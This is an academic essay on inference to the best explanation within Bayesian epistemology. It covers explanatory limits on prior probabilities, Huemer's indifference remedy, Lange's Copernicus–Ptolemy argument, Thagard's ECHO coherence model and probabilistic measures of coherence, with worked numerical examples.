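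An example from Tešić and colleagues raises another difficulty. A researcher has three curves that might relate house prices to income, and she wonders whether a survey will produce a certain set of data. They count a curve as the better explanation if it has the better score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. But the score follows mathematically from the curves and the data. On the usual assumption that people know all mathematics, the researcher would already know which curve scores best, so she could not learn X.

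The same problem affects their proposed explanation of Douven's 2013 coin-toss simulations, in which agents who gave a bonus to the best explanation sometimes did better than agents who conditionalized. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the conditionalizers were ignoring relevant explanatory facts. But each hypothesis gives the coin a different bias, and the tosses determine which hypothesis explains them best, so an agent who had conditionalized on the tosses had no further explanatory facts to learn.

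The model is more useful when nobody can work out X from the evidence, as in the blond hair case. Tešić and colleagues also extend it to the possibility that every hypothesis under consideration is false. Learning that none of these hypotheses explains the evidence well enough can then raise the credence that the true hypothesis is one nobody has thought of. This would help Dellsén's detective, who could rank her three suspicions but couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

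### What happens to the four claims

The claim that explanatoriness is evidence is false if it means that learning X should always raise a person's credence in H. Joe's case refutes that version, and Jack and Jill's case does so without frequency data. A restricted version is true: given O, X supports H when X is more likely if H is true than if H is false, as it was for the gardener and the police. But any other proposition that meets this condition also supports H, so the condition gives explanation no special standing without an argument such as Lange's.

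The bonus claim is harder to defend, even though it does not depend on anyone learning X and so might seem untouched by the equality. A doctor who adds a bonus for unification to her 0.09 for lupus moves away from the frequency she knows, and does so for every such patient she sees. When good frequency data exist, the bonus therefore makes her credences worse by a standard that even most defenders of IBE accept. Without such data, the case against the bonus has to rest on the arguments about betting, accuracy and coherence.

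The lupus case also causes trouble for the fit claim, although Roche and Sober do not discuss this. The doctor judges lupus a better explanation than flu with Bloom's disease but is no more confident in it. This violates the fit claim, even though her credences are exactly right. Since the claim has wide scope, she could comply by withdrawing that judgement. But if she means only that lupus unifies the symptoms, the judgement is true and she has no reason to withdraw it. The fit claim is therefore plausible only if "better" means better given the frequencies.

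Roche and Sober think their argument also counts against the prior claim, because a person's prior is often the posterior they reached on earlier evidence. If explanatoriness added nothing to that posterior, it adds nothing to the prior. This reasoning covers priors that rest on earlier evidence, but Roche and Sober need a separate argument for credences that rest on none. The prior claim also covers conditional credences, such as how likely the police should think X is if Smith is the thief. The probability axioms do not settle that credence. Someone who says it should be lower than two-thirds is relying on the prior claim, and the figures on smoking and lupus do not show that this person is wrong.

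## Explanatory constraints on prior probabilities

The claim that explanatory considerations limit which credences a person can rationally start with does not specify those limits. Philosophers who have tried to specify them all give explanation a role in setting the priors and likelihoods, and leave the updating to conditionalization. They disagree about whether people merely tend to use explanation this way or whether reason requires it.

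Lipton makes the more modest proposal. Bayes' theorem requires probabilities that people often don't have. A doctor without patient records can still work out how a disease would damage the small blood vessels and where the damage would show, and conclude that the disease makes a rash and aching joints very likely. In a passage that Lange quotes, Lipton describes this as using loveliness as "a barometer of likelihood". He thinks explanatory judgements also help to produce priors.

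Samir Okasha holds that if you regard one hypothesis as a better explanation of the evidence than another, you must give it a higher prior, a higher likelihood, or both. In Lange's counterexample, Jones has an infection. One hypothesis is that he touched infected matter, and another is that his blood contains antibodies to the infection. Only the first could explain the infection, since antibodies are an effect of it. But the first might have both a lower prior (0.01 against 0.1) and a lower likelihood (0.2 against 0.4).

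Okasha's rule fails even when restricted to hypotheses that would each explain the evidence. An astronomer working shortly before Galileo's telescopic discoveries might have thought that Copernicus's system explained the planets' motions better than Ptolemy's, and that both fitted the observations about equally well. She might still have given Copernicus's system the lower prior because it clashed with accepted physics. The defensible version is the weaker claim that explanatory merit always contributes something to the prior or the likelihood, though other considerations may outweigh it.

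### A neighbour with the same priors

Douven raises a difficulty. Suppose you set your priors by thinking about explanations, and your neighbour has the same priors for no explanatory reason. If you both conditionalize on the same evidence, you will continue to agree about everything. A subjective Bayesian, who demands only the probability axioms and conditionalization, has no grounds to criticize either of you. On this view, explanation is part of how you arrived at your credences but has no bearing on whether they are rational.

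In *Locating IBE in the Bayesian Framework*, Weisberg (2009) similarly argues that subjective Bayesianism can accommodate IBE only by removing much of its substance. Someone can be very confident that H explains the evidence better than its rival, yet consider H less probable than the rival given that evidence, without breaking any standard Bayesian rule. Weisberg concludes that anyone who wants to combine IBE with Bayesian reasoning should adopt a strongly objective Bayesianism, in which explanatory considerations help determine which priors are correct.

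On that view the neighbour is less of a problem. His credences are right, but only by luck. Epistemologists commonly distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding it because of those reasons, and the neighbour has good reasons but doesn't hold his credences because of them. The objection therefore works against people who want explanation to matter without constraining priors. It doesn't affect Lipton's claim about how scientists arrive at their probabilities, which would be true even if other people reached the same probabilities by luck.

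### Dividing up the possibilities

An objective Bayesian has to say which priors are correct. The best-known rule is the Principle of Indifference, which requires equal credence in alternatives when there is no reason to favour one of them. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, considers the principle nearly true by definition. If a credence measures how much reason a person has to believe something, unequal credences in two alternatives imply that she has more reason to believe one of them.

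The difficulty is that the same proposition can get different priors depending on how one partitions the possibilities, that is, divides them into alternatives of which exactly one is true. In one of Huemer's examples, Sue has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and the trip took less than an hour and a half exactly if that speed was above 66⅔. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

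Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* recalls a similar puzzle from van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we are indifferent over side lengths, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. But a cube has sides under half a foot exactly when its faces have areas under a quarter of a square foot, and indifference over areas gives that a probability of 1/4.

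Some partitions are plainly artificial. An unknown playing card has a probability of 1/6 of being the four of clubs if we treat "three", "four" and "something else" as equally likely, and then treat a four as equally likely to be a club or not. But the natural alternatives are the 52 cards. With Sue's trip, both partitions seem natural.

### Putting causes before effects

Huemer's remedy is to assign equal credences at the most explanatorily basic level. He calls one fact explanatorily prior to another if the first is the right sort of fact to help explain the second, but not vice versa. Causes are prior to their effects, earlier events to later ones, and the parts of a thing to the whole. A fact is also prior to any fact that holds in virtue of it, so the way an object's particles are arranged is prior to its being a chair. Priority does not guarantee an explanation, since an earlier event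 may have nothing to do with a later one.

He tests the remedy on two further cases. In the first, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, having arranged for a lamp to be on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The draw determines the state of the lamp, so indifference applies to the three colours. In the second, scientists have built a conscious brain and put it in one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Whether the brain is in pain depends on its physical state, so indifference applies to the four million states and not to "pain, pleasure or neither".

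| Question | Equal credence at the dependent level | Equal credence at the prior level |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Is the brain in pain? | 1/3 | 0.025 |
| Did Sue's trip take under an hour and a half? | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The right-hand answers for the lamp and the brain are hard to dispute, but the answer for Sue's trip is less clear. Huemer favours 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, her speed causes the trip's duration. But if Sue had to be somewhere at noon and drove accordingly, the time available explains her speed. The puzzle does not specify which explanation is correct, so someone applying the remedy may lack the causal fact it requires. Smithson doubts that the remedy settles the case of the cubes either, and Huemer accepts that it leaves some puzzles unsolved.

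### Four white balls

The remedy is meant to defend induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Suppose a machine draws balls one at a time, each either white or black, by a process nobody understands, and the first four are white. How confident should an observer be that the fifth will be white?

One partition consists of the complete sequences. Five draws have 32 possible sequences, so each gets a credence of 1/32. Only two begin with four whites, one ending in white and the other in black, so after four whites the probability of a fifth is 1/2. The probability of another white would still be 1/2 after a thousand whites. The inductive sceptic takes this position, treating every process as if it were a coin known to be fair. It is consistent with the probability axioms, and its partition is natural.

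But the machine presumably has some chance *c* of drawing white each time, and this chance helps to explain the sequence. Huemer therefore applies indifference to the possible values of *c*, from 0 to 1. For a given value, the probability of *i* whites in a row is *c* multiplied by itself *i* times. Averaging over all the values gives 1/(*i* + 1):

- P(first four white) = 1/5
- P(first five white) = 1/6
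- P(fifth white, given that the first four were white) = (1/6) / (1/5) = 5/6

After *i* white outcomes and no black ones, the Rule of Succession gives the probability of another white as (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 99 per cent after 98 whites. Pierre-Simon Laplace and others used this rule, which follows from treating every proportion of whites as equally likely. But that choice is arbitrary without a reason to assign equal probabilities to proportions rather than to sequences. Explanatory priority is meant to supply that reason.

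After four whites, the observer's credence that *c* is above one half rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. Huemer says an explanationist could describe this as inferring that a high chance best explains the run, though he doesn't much mind whether it counts as IBE. His argument uses only the fact that chances help to explain outcomes, not simplicity, unification or the other virtues. It therefore supports a role for explanation in setting priors, but doesn't show that more virtuous hypotheses deserve higher priors.

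The remedy's result also depends on a view about chance. David Lewis and other followers of David Hume hold that laws of nature summarize what happens rather than govern it. If they are right, the individual draws are prior to the chance, and the remedy assigns equal credence to the sequences, which again gives 1/2. Huemer counts this against the Humean view, but a Humean who finds induction reasonable can reject the remedy instead.

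A further difficulty arises if someone draws the balls from an urn of 100 and puts each one back. Parts are prior to wholes on Huemer's list, so the colour of each ball is prior to the proportion of white balls. If every way of colouring the 100 balls is equally likely, then after four white draws the probability of a fifth is only about 0.52, because the next draw has roughly a 4 per cent chance of returning a ball already seen, and any other ball is as likely to be black as white. But a machine may have filled the urn, with some fixed chance of adding a white ball each time. That chance is prior to the colours, and indifference about it raises the probability of a fifth white draw to about 0.84.

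So the answer depends on how far back the observer traces the explanation. Huemer advises using the most basic level one knows of. When people discover a deeper level, he says, they should revise their credences to what they would have been had they known of it from the start. He admits that this revision is not conditionalization, and compares it to correcting one's credences after proving a new theorem. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that conditionalization is no longer the only rule for updating credences.

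### Why expect the chance to stay the same

The calculation for the machine assumes that *c* never changes, which an inductive sceptic has no reason to grant. According to Smithson, the published version of Huemer's paper tries to do without this assumption. If someone gives any credence above zero to the hypothesis that the chance is stable, and thinks that otherwise the draws behave like tosses of a fair coin, then a run of whites soon makes the stable hypothesis the more probable one, because a long run is so improbable with a fair coin. If the credence in stability is initially only 0.1, the probability of another white is 0.59 after four whites and 0.95 after twenty.

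Smithson replies that no sensible sceptic would choose such a weak alternative. The sceptic accepts that the past was regular and asks why the regularity should continue. Her hypothesis should be that the chance of drawing white was stable until now and is zero from now on, which fits the first four draws exactly as well as permanent stability does. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the probability of another white never rises above 1/2, however long the run of whites.

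A natural objection is that "stable until now" is only one of many possible times for a change, so it deserves only a small share of the credence. Smithson develops this objection into a rule that indifference should apply only to equally specific alternatives. But the rule also counts against permanent stability, which is a problem for defenders of induction. A chance can vary over time in vastly more ways than it can stay constant. If every possible history of the chance counts equally, its past values are no evidence about its next value, and the answer is again 1/2.

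Strict laws raise a related problem. If *c* is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the probability that it is exactly 1 is zero, so no run of whites could support a law that the machine must draw white. In a draft of his paper, Huemer therefore assigns a quarter of the prior to white being necessary and a quarter to its being impossible, and spreads the remaining half evenly over the values of *c* between 0 and 1. After 97 whites, the law then has a probability of 98 per cent. But after a single white, the next draw is 83 per cent likely to be white, which he calls "scarcely believable".

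People can use explanatory priority to decide which level to consider, but in these cases they must weigh hypotheses at the same level. Most people would say that a permanently stable chance deserves more credence than one that collapses after the fourth ball because it is simpler, or because it leaves no change unexplained, and both reasons appeal to explanatory virtues. An objective Bayesianism like Weisberg's can use explanatory considerations first to select the partition and then to weight the alternatives within it.

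Suppose the observer considers only permanent stability and collapse after the fourth ball, and gives stability nine times as much credence as collapse. Her credence in a fifth white ball is then 0.9 × 5/6, or 0.75, compared with about 0.42 under equal weights. This weighting gives the result the defender of induction wants, but the idea of a better explanation does not determine whether the ratio should be two, nine or ninety. Unlike Huemer's remedy, the weighting also assumes that simpler or less surprising hypotheses are more likely to be true, which the sceptic questions.

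### Credences that rest on no evidence

Roche and Sober's screening-off argument does not cover first priors, which rest on no evidence. Someone who shares their doubts about explanation might say that first priors are indeterminate, and that only data can make a credence reasonable or unreasonable.

Huemer answers that this would make every credence indeterminate. If the credences in E and in the conjunction of H and E have no values before any evidence comes in, then P(H | E), which is calculated from them, has no value either, however much evidence E contains. Alan Hájek avoids this step by treating conditional probabilities as basic, but Huemer points out that this does not determine what the conditional probabilities are.

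Observed frequencies alone do not determine what credence to have about the next case. After any run of white balls, a sceptic who considers every sequence equally likely and an observer who considers every chance of white equally likely will disagree about the next ball. Similarly, in Roche and Sober's smoking example, the researcher's credence of 0.7 that Joe smoked is reasonable only if her first priors allow a sample to be evidence about someone outside it. If they treated whether each person smoked as an independent toss of a fair coin, she would learn nothing about Joe from 10,000 other people. So Roche and Sober also need some limits on first priors, but the limits need not be explanatory. Laplace's indifference about proportions would be enough, although it seems arbitrary.

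Cabrera, in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, doubts that anyone can defend very general explanatory limits on priors, and prefers to treat IBE as a theory of when to accept a hypothesis. One obstacle is that some of the listed virtues make a hypothesis more informative without making it more probable. "The victim died at 3.10 a.m." is more precise than "The victim died during the night", but it can't be more probable, because it entails the second claim. A rule that gave higher priors to more precise hypotheses would therefore violate the probability axioms.

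Simplicity also has exceptions. Lange cites Francis Crick's warning that simplicity may be a useful guide in physics but often misleads in biology, where natural selection can build only on what is already there. A defender could answer that simplicity governs first priors, and that biologists have since acquired evidence that outweighs it. This answer is consistent, but it applies the rule to credences that no working scientist has, so the rule is hard to test against anyone's judgement. Cabrera's doubt seems justified for rules that give hypotheses with a certain virtue a higher prior whatever the subject. It has less force against explanatory priority, which led to convincing answers about both a lamp and a brain.

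### Lange's case against priors and likelihoods

Lange objects to the whole strategy of fitting explanatory quality into priors and likelihoods. His main example is the old observation that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each look brightest, and are nearest to the Earth, when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. On Copernicus's model, this follows from the layout, because the Earth is then passing between the planet and the Sun. On Ptolemy's model, each planet travels round a small circle whose centre circles the Earth, and the observation holds only if each small circle turns at exactly the rate at which the Sun goes round the Earth.

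Ptolemy's model has an open version and a tuned version. The open version leaves the speeds unspecified, so it makes the observation improbable and has a lower likelihood than Copernicus's model. The tuned version includes the matching speeds, so it entails the observation, as Copernicus's model does, but it has a lower prior because it requires such special speeds. Lange argues that both versions explain the observation badly because they rely on a suspicious match between speeds. A theory that places this one defect in the likelihood for one version and in the prior for the other does not identify what is wrong with both. In his view, such a theory treats poor explanatory quality as a by-product of low probability, when it should be a reason for low credence.

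Lange does not demand that a virtue always work in the same way. Elliott Sober has argued that simplicity matters through likelihoods when biologists reconstruct family trees, and through priors when they ask whether selection acts on groups or individuals. Lange has no objection, because different background beliefs make simplicity relevant in those two cases, whereas the background beliefs are the same for the two versions of Ptolemy's model.

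One possible reply uses invented numbers. Suppose Copernicus's model and the open version of Ptolemy's each have a prior of 0.5, and the probability of matching speeds is 0.01 if Ptolemy is right.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ptolemy, speeds open | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Ptolemy, speeds tuned | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

Both versions of Ptolemy's model end up with a probability of about 1 per cent. (They overlap, so only one counts in the sum.) Lange anticipates this and answers that the justifications still differ. But both justifications rest on the same credence of 0.01 that the speeds match, given Ptolemy's layout. This credence is a likelihood if the hypothesis leaves out the speeds, and part of the prior if it includes them. A defender of the claim about priors can say that explanatory considerations limit this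 credence, and so treat the two versions alike.

Lange also argues that low probability is not the defect. If he drops a pencil, it is unlikely to land on any particular spot. Landing on an X that he had marked on the floor is no more unlikely, but it is suspicious. A Bayesian can explain the difference by pointing to a rival hypothesis, that he aimed at the X, which makes that spot probable and others improbable. Matching speeds are suspicious for a similar reason, since a common cause would make them match. This leaves open why anyone should take the common cause seriously to begin with, which is the question Lange's own proposal is most useful for answering.

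He thinks people learn what sort of explanation to expect from the explanations they have already found. Suppose several people develop the same stomach trouble, and it turns out that they all ate the same tainted food. Early in someone's experience of such cases, this discovery gives some support to other hypotheses that trace a shared symptom to a common cause, including, very slightly, Copernicus's. The reasoning needs only conditionalization:

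1. If hypothesis H is true, the evidence has an explanation of a certain kind. Call this consequence K.
2. A person discovers D, that some other fact has an explanation of that kind.
3. She expects the two facts to have similar explanations, so D raises her credence in K.
4. If D bears on H only through K, it must raise her credence in H as well.

Suppose her credence is 0.2 in H and 0.5 in K. Because H entails K, her credence in H given K is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If D raises her credence in K to 0.6, her credence in H rises to 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

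Lange does not have to show that simple hypotheses are generally true, since experience in a field such as sociology may favour explanations with many causes. He also uses the account to explain how people could discover laws of nature. If a mother repeatedly fails to divide 22 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, she fails because the task is impossible. Discoveries of this kind give some reason to think that nobody has ever changed the universe's total electric charge because nobody could. This supports the view that charge conservation is a law rather than a mere regularity.

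Lange's proposal shows that explanations can be evidence without a bonus, but it does not replace limits on priors. Its third step requires a person to expect similar facts to have similar explanations, and Lange says that rationality alone does not oblige her to expect this in a given case. If she considers the tainted food irrelevant to every other illness, his account cannot identify a mistake. Weisberg's worry about the freedom of subjective Bayesians therefore also applies to the expectations people bring to each newly discovered explanation. To criticise this person, we need some limit on her conditional credences, which the claim about priors was supposed to supply.

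### What kind of norm this is

The limits Weisberg wants on priors are substantive, since no structural norm could fault Victor's consistent preference for convoluted explanations. Lipton's proposal describes how scientists arrive at their probabilities, so it is neither a structural nor a substantive norm.

In Lange's account, if a person has the expectations in his third step and satisfies the condition in his fourth, the axioms and conditionalization require her to become more confident in H. This is a structural requirement, which an outsider could check without knowing any astronomy. Whether she ought to have those expectations is a substantive question, because the answer depends on her experience with other explanations.

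Huemer's remedy looks formal but is substantive too. He insists that the relevant priority lies in the world, not in anyone's concepts. Two people who learned the concepts of speed and duration in different orders should still agree about Sue's trip. A similar but structural norm would require a person to spread her credence evenly over one set of alternatives if she believes that set is prior to another and sees no reason to favour any of its members. Someone who knows how the marble controlled the lamp and still starts at 1/2 for the lamp being on would violate this norm. But a Humean could stay at 1/2 after four white draws, or after a thousand, without violating it, because she believes that the draws are prior to the chance. Huemer can call her irrational only if chances govern what happens, and he can't show that by examining her credences.

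## Explanatory coherence among beliefs

The Humean's credences fit her view of what explains what, but that fit involves only a few attitudes at a time. Coherentists consider everything a person believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they hold that beliefs are justified because they fit together, much as several witnesses who agree can settle a case that none of them could settle alone. Bayesians usually use "coherence" to mean obeying the probability axioms, but coherentists require more than that. Explanatory coherentists think coherence consists mainly in some beliefs explaining others. If they are right, explaining well is most of what a hypothesis needs to have support.

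### Thagard's principles

The philosopher Paul Thagard worked out his version in enough detail to run it as a computer program, called ECHO. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists seven principles:

1. Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these ties are.
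3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: contradictory propositions "incohere", or resist holding together.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the rest. It is less acceptable if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and most of the others remain unexplained.

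In ECHO, each proposition is a node with an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Links between nodes have positive weights if the propositions cohere and negative weights if they incohere. A special evidence node, fixed at 1, sends activation to the nodes that represent data. The user has to specify which propositions explain which others.

At each step, the program works out a node's net input by multiplying each neighbour's activation by the weight of the link and adding up the results. It then updates the node's activation *a*:

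- If the net input is positive, new *a* = 0.95*a* + net × (1 − *a*)
- Otherwise, new *a* = 0.95*a* + net × (*a* + 1)

The factor of 0.95 makes activations decay by 5 per cent at each step. Thagard sets the positive weights at 0.04 and the negative ones at −0.06, because networks with these values tend to settle quickly.

### Two hypotheses and two data

Suppose the gardener observes that her plants died (E1) and that the soil is sodden (E2). Waterlogging (H1) would explain both, while a hard frost (H2) would explain only the deaths. The two hypotheses compete to explain E1, so a negative link joins them.

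Everything except the evidence node starts at 0. After one step, both data stand at 0.04. After two, H1 has 0.04 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.0032, and H2, which draws on only one datum, has 0.0016. Both keep rising for a while, but H1 rises faster and eventually pushes H2 below zero. The network settles here:

| Node | Final activation |
|---|---|
| E1: the plants died | 0.52 |
| E2: the soil is sodden | 0.55 |
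| H1: waterlogging | 0.51 |
| H2: frost | −0.17 |

ECHO sensibly accepts waterlogging and rejects frost, but an activation of 0.51 does not mean that waterlogging is 51 per cent probable. Thagard suggests converting the activations of contradictory hypotheses to probabilities by adding 1 to each, halving the results, and scaling the two figures so that they sum to 1. This gives about 0.64 for waterlogging and 0.36 for frost. However, if the weight of the negative link is set to −0.1, which is still within the range Thagard tested, the activations become 0.64 and −0.47, and the converted figures become 0.76 and 0.24, even though the gardener has learned nothing new.

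The network also lacks information that a Bayesian would need. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable and make the deaths equally likely, and waterlogging gives sodden soil a probability of 0.9. If the soil would be sodden 60 per cent of the time after a frost, the posterior for waterlogging is 0.6. If it would be sodden only 1 per cent of the time, the posterior is 0.99. ECHO's output is the same in both cases. Thagard lets users state how strong an explanation is, but frost does not explain the sodden soil at all, so the network has no link on which to record the difference.

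Thagard defends ECHO by arguing that people rarely have the probabilities. His largest network, which covers the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, has 143 propositions. Judea Pearl's probabilistic networks need fewer probabilities because they record only how each variable depends on its direct causes, but Thagard calculates that a Pearl version of his network would still need 45,348 conditional probabilities. ECHO's weights would supply only 469 of them. He concludes that probability theory suits "Eternal Beings" and that people need explanatory coherence. This is a reason to use ECHO when the probabilities are missing, and Thagard accepts that ECHO may give a defective answer when they are all known.

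Thagard also argues that explanatory coherence constrains probabilities, which would make it a source of limits for the prior claim. If two hypotheses explain a fact together, he reasonably requires the fact to be more probable given both than given either alone. But for competing hypotheses, his translation requires the fact to be *less* probable given both. This is strange, because a burglary and an earthquake can each set off an alarm, and the alarm is hardly less likely to sound if both happen. Bayesians explain the rivalry differently. Once Holmes hears on the radio that there was an earthquake, he no longer needs a burglar to account for the alarm, so his credence in a burglary falls back towards the usual rate. Thagard notes that Pearl's method captures this in simple networks, and it does so without the strange constraint.

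### Poston's explanatory systems

Ted Poston's coherentism relies on explanatory virtue rather than on a network. According to Syndicate's 2016 symposium on his book *Reason and Explanation*, he holds that a person has justification for believing p if p belongs to a sufficiently virtuous explanatory system that is more virtuous than any relevant competitor. A system is more virtuous if it explains more, is simpler, and does less damage to what the person already believes. Poston does not define explanation in other terms, because he thinks people grasp it before they grasp most of the notions philosophers use to analyse it.

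We can use this theory to criticize Victor, who likes convoluted explanations, because his tastes do not determine which system is simpler. The theory is therefore more demanding than a structural norm. But it concerns whether to believe something and does not assign credences. If we turn it into a rule about credences, the lupus case is again a problem, because the more unified diagnosis is no more probable than its rival.

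In the book, Poston accepts that coherence cannot raise the probability of a belief unless the data have some initial probability. To account for that initial probability, he adopts a limited conservatism: if a person has no evidence either way on a question, merely believing an answer gives her some justification for it. His examples include the belief that memory is reliable, since any evidence for it would already rely on memory.

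The contributors to the symposium mostly attack Poston's conservatism. Ian Schnee points out that someone who believed the opposite, also without evidence, would be equally justified. Georgi Gardiner objects that a belief could be justified with no evidence at all and lose that justification as soon as meagre evidence came in. Thomas Dabay asks what Poston can say to someone with a rival system that is also minimally virtuous. Poston can insist on his own starting points, which is dogmatic, or appeal to some further justification, which makes the conservatism unnecessary, or admit that neither system is better, which is scepticism. Subjective Bayesians face a similar problem with first priors, and Poston's conservatism does not seem to solve it any better than they do.

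### Coherence as a number

Other philosophers define coherence by means of probabilities. David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed a measure of overlap, and Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of how far two claims exceed the overlap they would have by chance:

- Overlap = P(H and E) / P(H or E)
- Shogenji's measure = P(H and E) / (P(H) × P(E))

Glass suggests using a measure of this kind to rank explanations, so that the best explanation is the hypothesis that coheres most with the evidence. For the clinic's patient with a rash and aching joints, the two measures disagree:

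| Illness | Posterior | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common infection | 0.917 | 0.099 | 0.93 |
| Rare disease | 0.083 | 0.083 | 8.3 |

Shogenji's measure equals P(E | H) / P(E), so it always favours the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. Overlap is high only if the likelihood and the posterior are both high. In this case overlap narrowly favours the infection. If the infection caused both symptoms in 5 per cent of cases instead of 10, it would still be more than five times as probable as the disease (0.85 against 0.15), but the disease would have three times the overlap (0.15 against 0.05). Overlap might still be a good measure of how well a hypothesis explains the symptoms, but a doctor who used it to decide which illness the patient probably has would wrongly choose the disease.

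Another proposal is to identify coherence with explanatory power. On this view, a hypothesis is coherent to the degree that it unifies the phenomena, explains them deeply and is simple, so adding coherence to the list of virtues would be circular. If so, coherence cannot support a hypothesis beyond the support those virtues already give it, and whether it raises probability depends on whether those virtues do.

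### Coherent stories that are false

The oldest objection to coherentism is that a well-constructed novel is also coherent, and that for any coherent system of beliefs there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. Thagard's principle of data priority is meant to answer this objection by giving observations some acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore classes his theory as a weak form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs.

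Peter Klein and Ted Warfield added a probabilistic objection in 1994. Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they cannot be more likely to all be true, because the added claim could also be false.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the fact that people reported the claims. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of the pets in a town are penguins, 1 per cent are other flightless birds, 48 per cent are birds that fly, and the other 50 per cent are not birds and cannot fly. Each speaker is independently four times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is about 0.08. After Rick has spoken, the probability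 that all three claims are true is about 0.14, so the larger and more coherent set is now more probable.

### When agreement helps

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which coherence is evidence of truth. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, and their agreement makes it probable because witnesses giving false accounts would be unlikely to give the same one.

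Olsson's model of this case, with invented numbers, shows how it works. A crime has ten equally likely suspects, including Forbes. The probability that Jones and Smith both saw the crime and will name the culprit correctly is 0.05. Otherwise, each names a suspect at random.

- If Jones names Forbes, the probability that Forbes is guilty rises from 0.10 to 0.145.
- If Smith independently names Forbes too, it rises to 0.41.
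- If Smith is only repeating what Jones said, it stays at 0.145.
- If both witnesses are certain to be guessing, it stays at 0.10 however well they agree.

Most of the support in the second case comes from the witnesses' agreement, which raises the probability that they are reliable from 0.05 to about 0.34. A single report could not do this, and agreement does it only because the witnesses are independent and already had some chance of being reliable.

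Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement among independent reports can support a claim even if no report has any credibility of its own. Huemer proved in 1997 that this is false on the usual definitions of independence and credibility. If each report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, and the reports are independent both given that the claim is true and given that it is false, then the two reports together also leave it unchanged. Huemer has since come to think that these definitions do not capture what coherentists mean, though they remain standard.

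### A snake in the house

In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that a person's credence must respond to single reports before it can respond to their agreement. One night he saw a curious shadow in his son's room. Later his son, aged about two, said something like "snake", and a few days after that his daughter, who often played make-believe, said, "Oh, it's a snake." Poston says that none of these events alone affected his credence that there was a snake in the house. Together they led him to search the room, and he found a snake.

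A simpler account is that each event did affect his credence, but too little for him to notice. Suppose he started with a credence of 1 in 10,000, and each event was independently ten times as likely if there was a snake. His credence would have risen to 0.1 per cent, then 1 per cent, then 9 per cent, and only the last would make most parents move the furniture. Poston answers that an ideal reasoner might respond this way but doesn't have to.

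Poston offers two models of a reasoner who responds differently. In the first, the father assumes with a credence of 1 that the events have nothing to do with snakes, then gives up that assumption when the events turn out to fit together. Conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1, so Poston borrows a rule from Christopher Meacham that allows people to replace their credences with ones that better reflect their standards of evidence. The father is correcting an assumption, so he isn't giving the best explanation a bonus in credence. But he does depart from conditionalization, in a way similar to the departure Huemer needs when people discover a deeper level of explanation.

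The second model keeps conditionalization and adds a proposition, C, that the evidence is coherent. Someone who gets a single report learns that report and that C is false, and her credence does not change. Someone who gets two matching reports learns both of them and C, and her credence rises. Poston gives a set of probabilities that meets these conditions, so such a reasoner is possible. But he also shows that under other probabilities, which fit the same assumptions about single reports and independence, learning the two reports and C lowers her credence. C therefore supports a hypothesis only for people with suitable conditional credences, just as the fact that H would explain O does, and Poston's model does not show that everyone should have them. He also admits that the model has odd features, such as allowing C to be true when both items of evidence are false.

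### More coherent but less probable

A more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and partly reliable. In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson compares two proofs of this, his own and an earlier one by Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Both proofs show that greater coherence, however it is measured, does not guarantee a higher probability, even with other things equal.

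Bovens and Hartmann compare sets of three claims, with a separate source for each claim. These invented probabilities illustrate the idea:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one false | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exactly two false | 0 | 0.9 |
| All three false | 0.7 | 0 |
| Probability that all are true, after good reports | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probability that all are true, after poor reports | 0.35 | 0.31 |

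A good report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a poor report is twice as likely if the claim is true. Good reports almost rule out two or three claims being false, so the main remaining risk is a single false claim, which only set A allows. Poor reports leave a serious chance that two claims are false, which counts against set B. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other set is more probable at some level of reliability.

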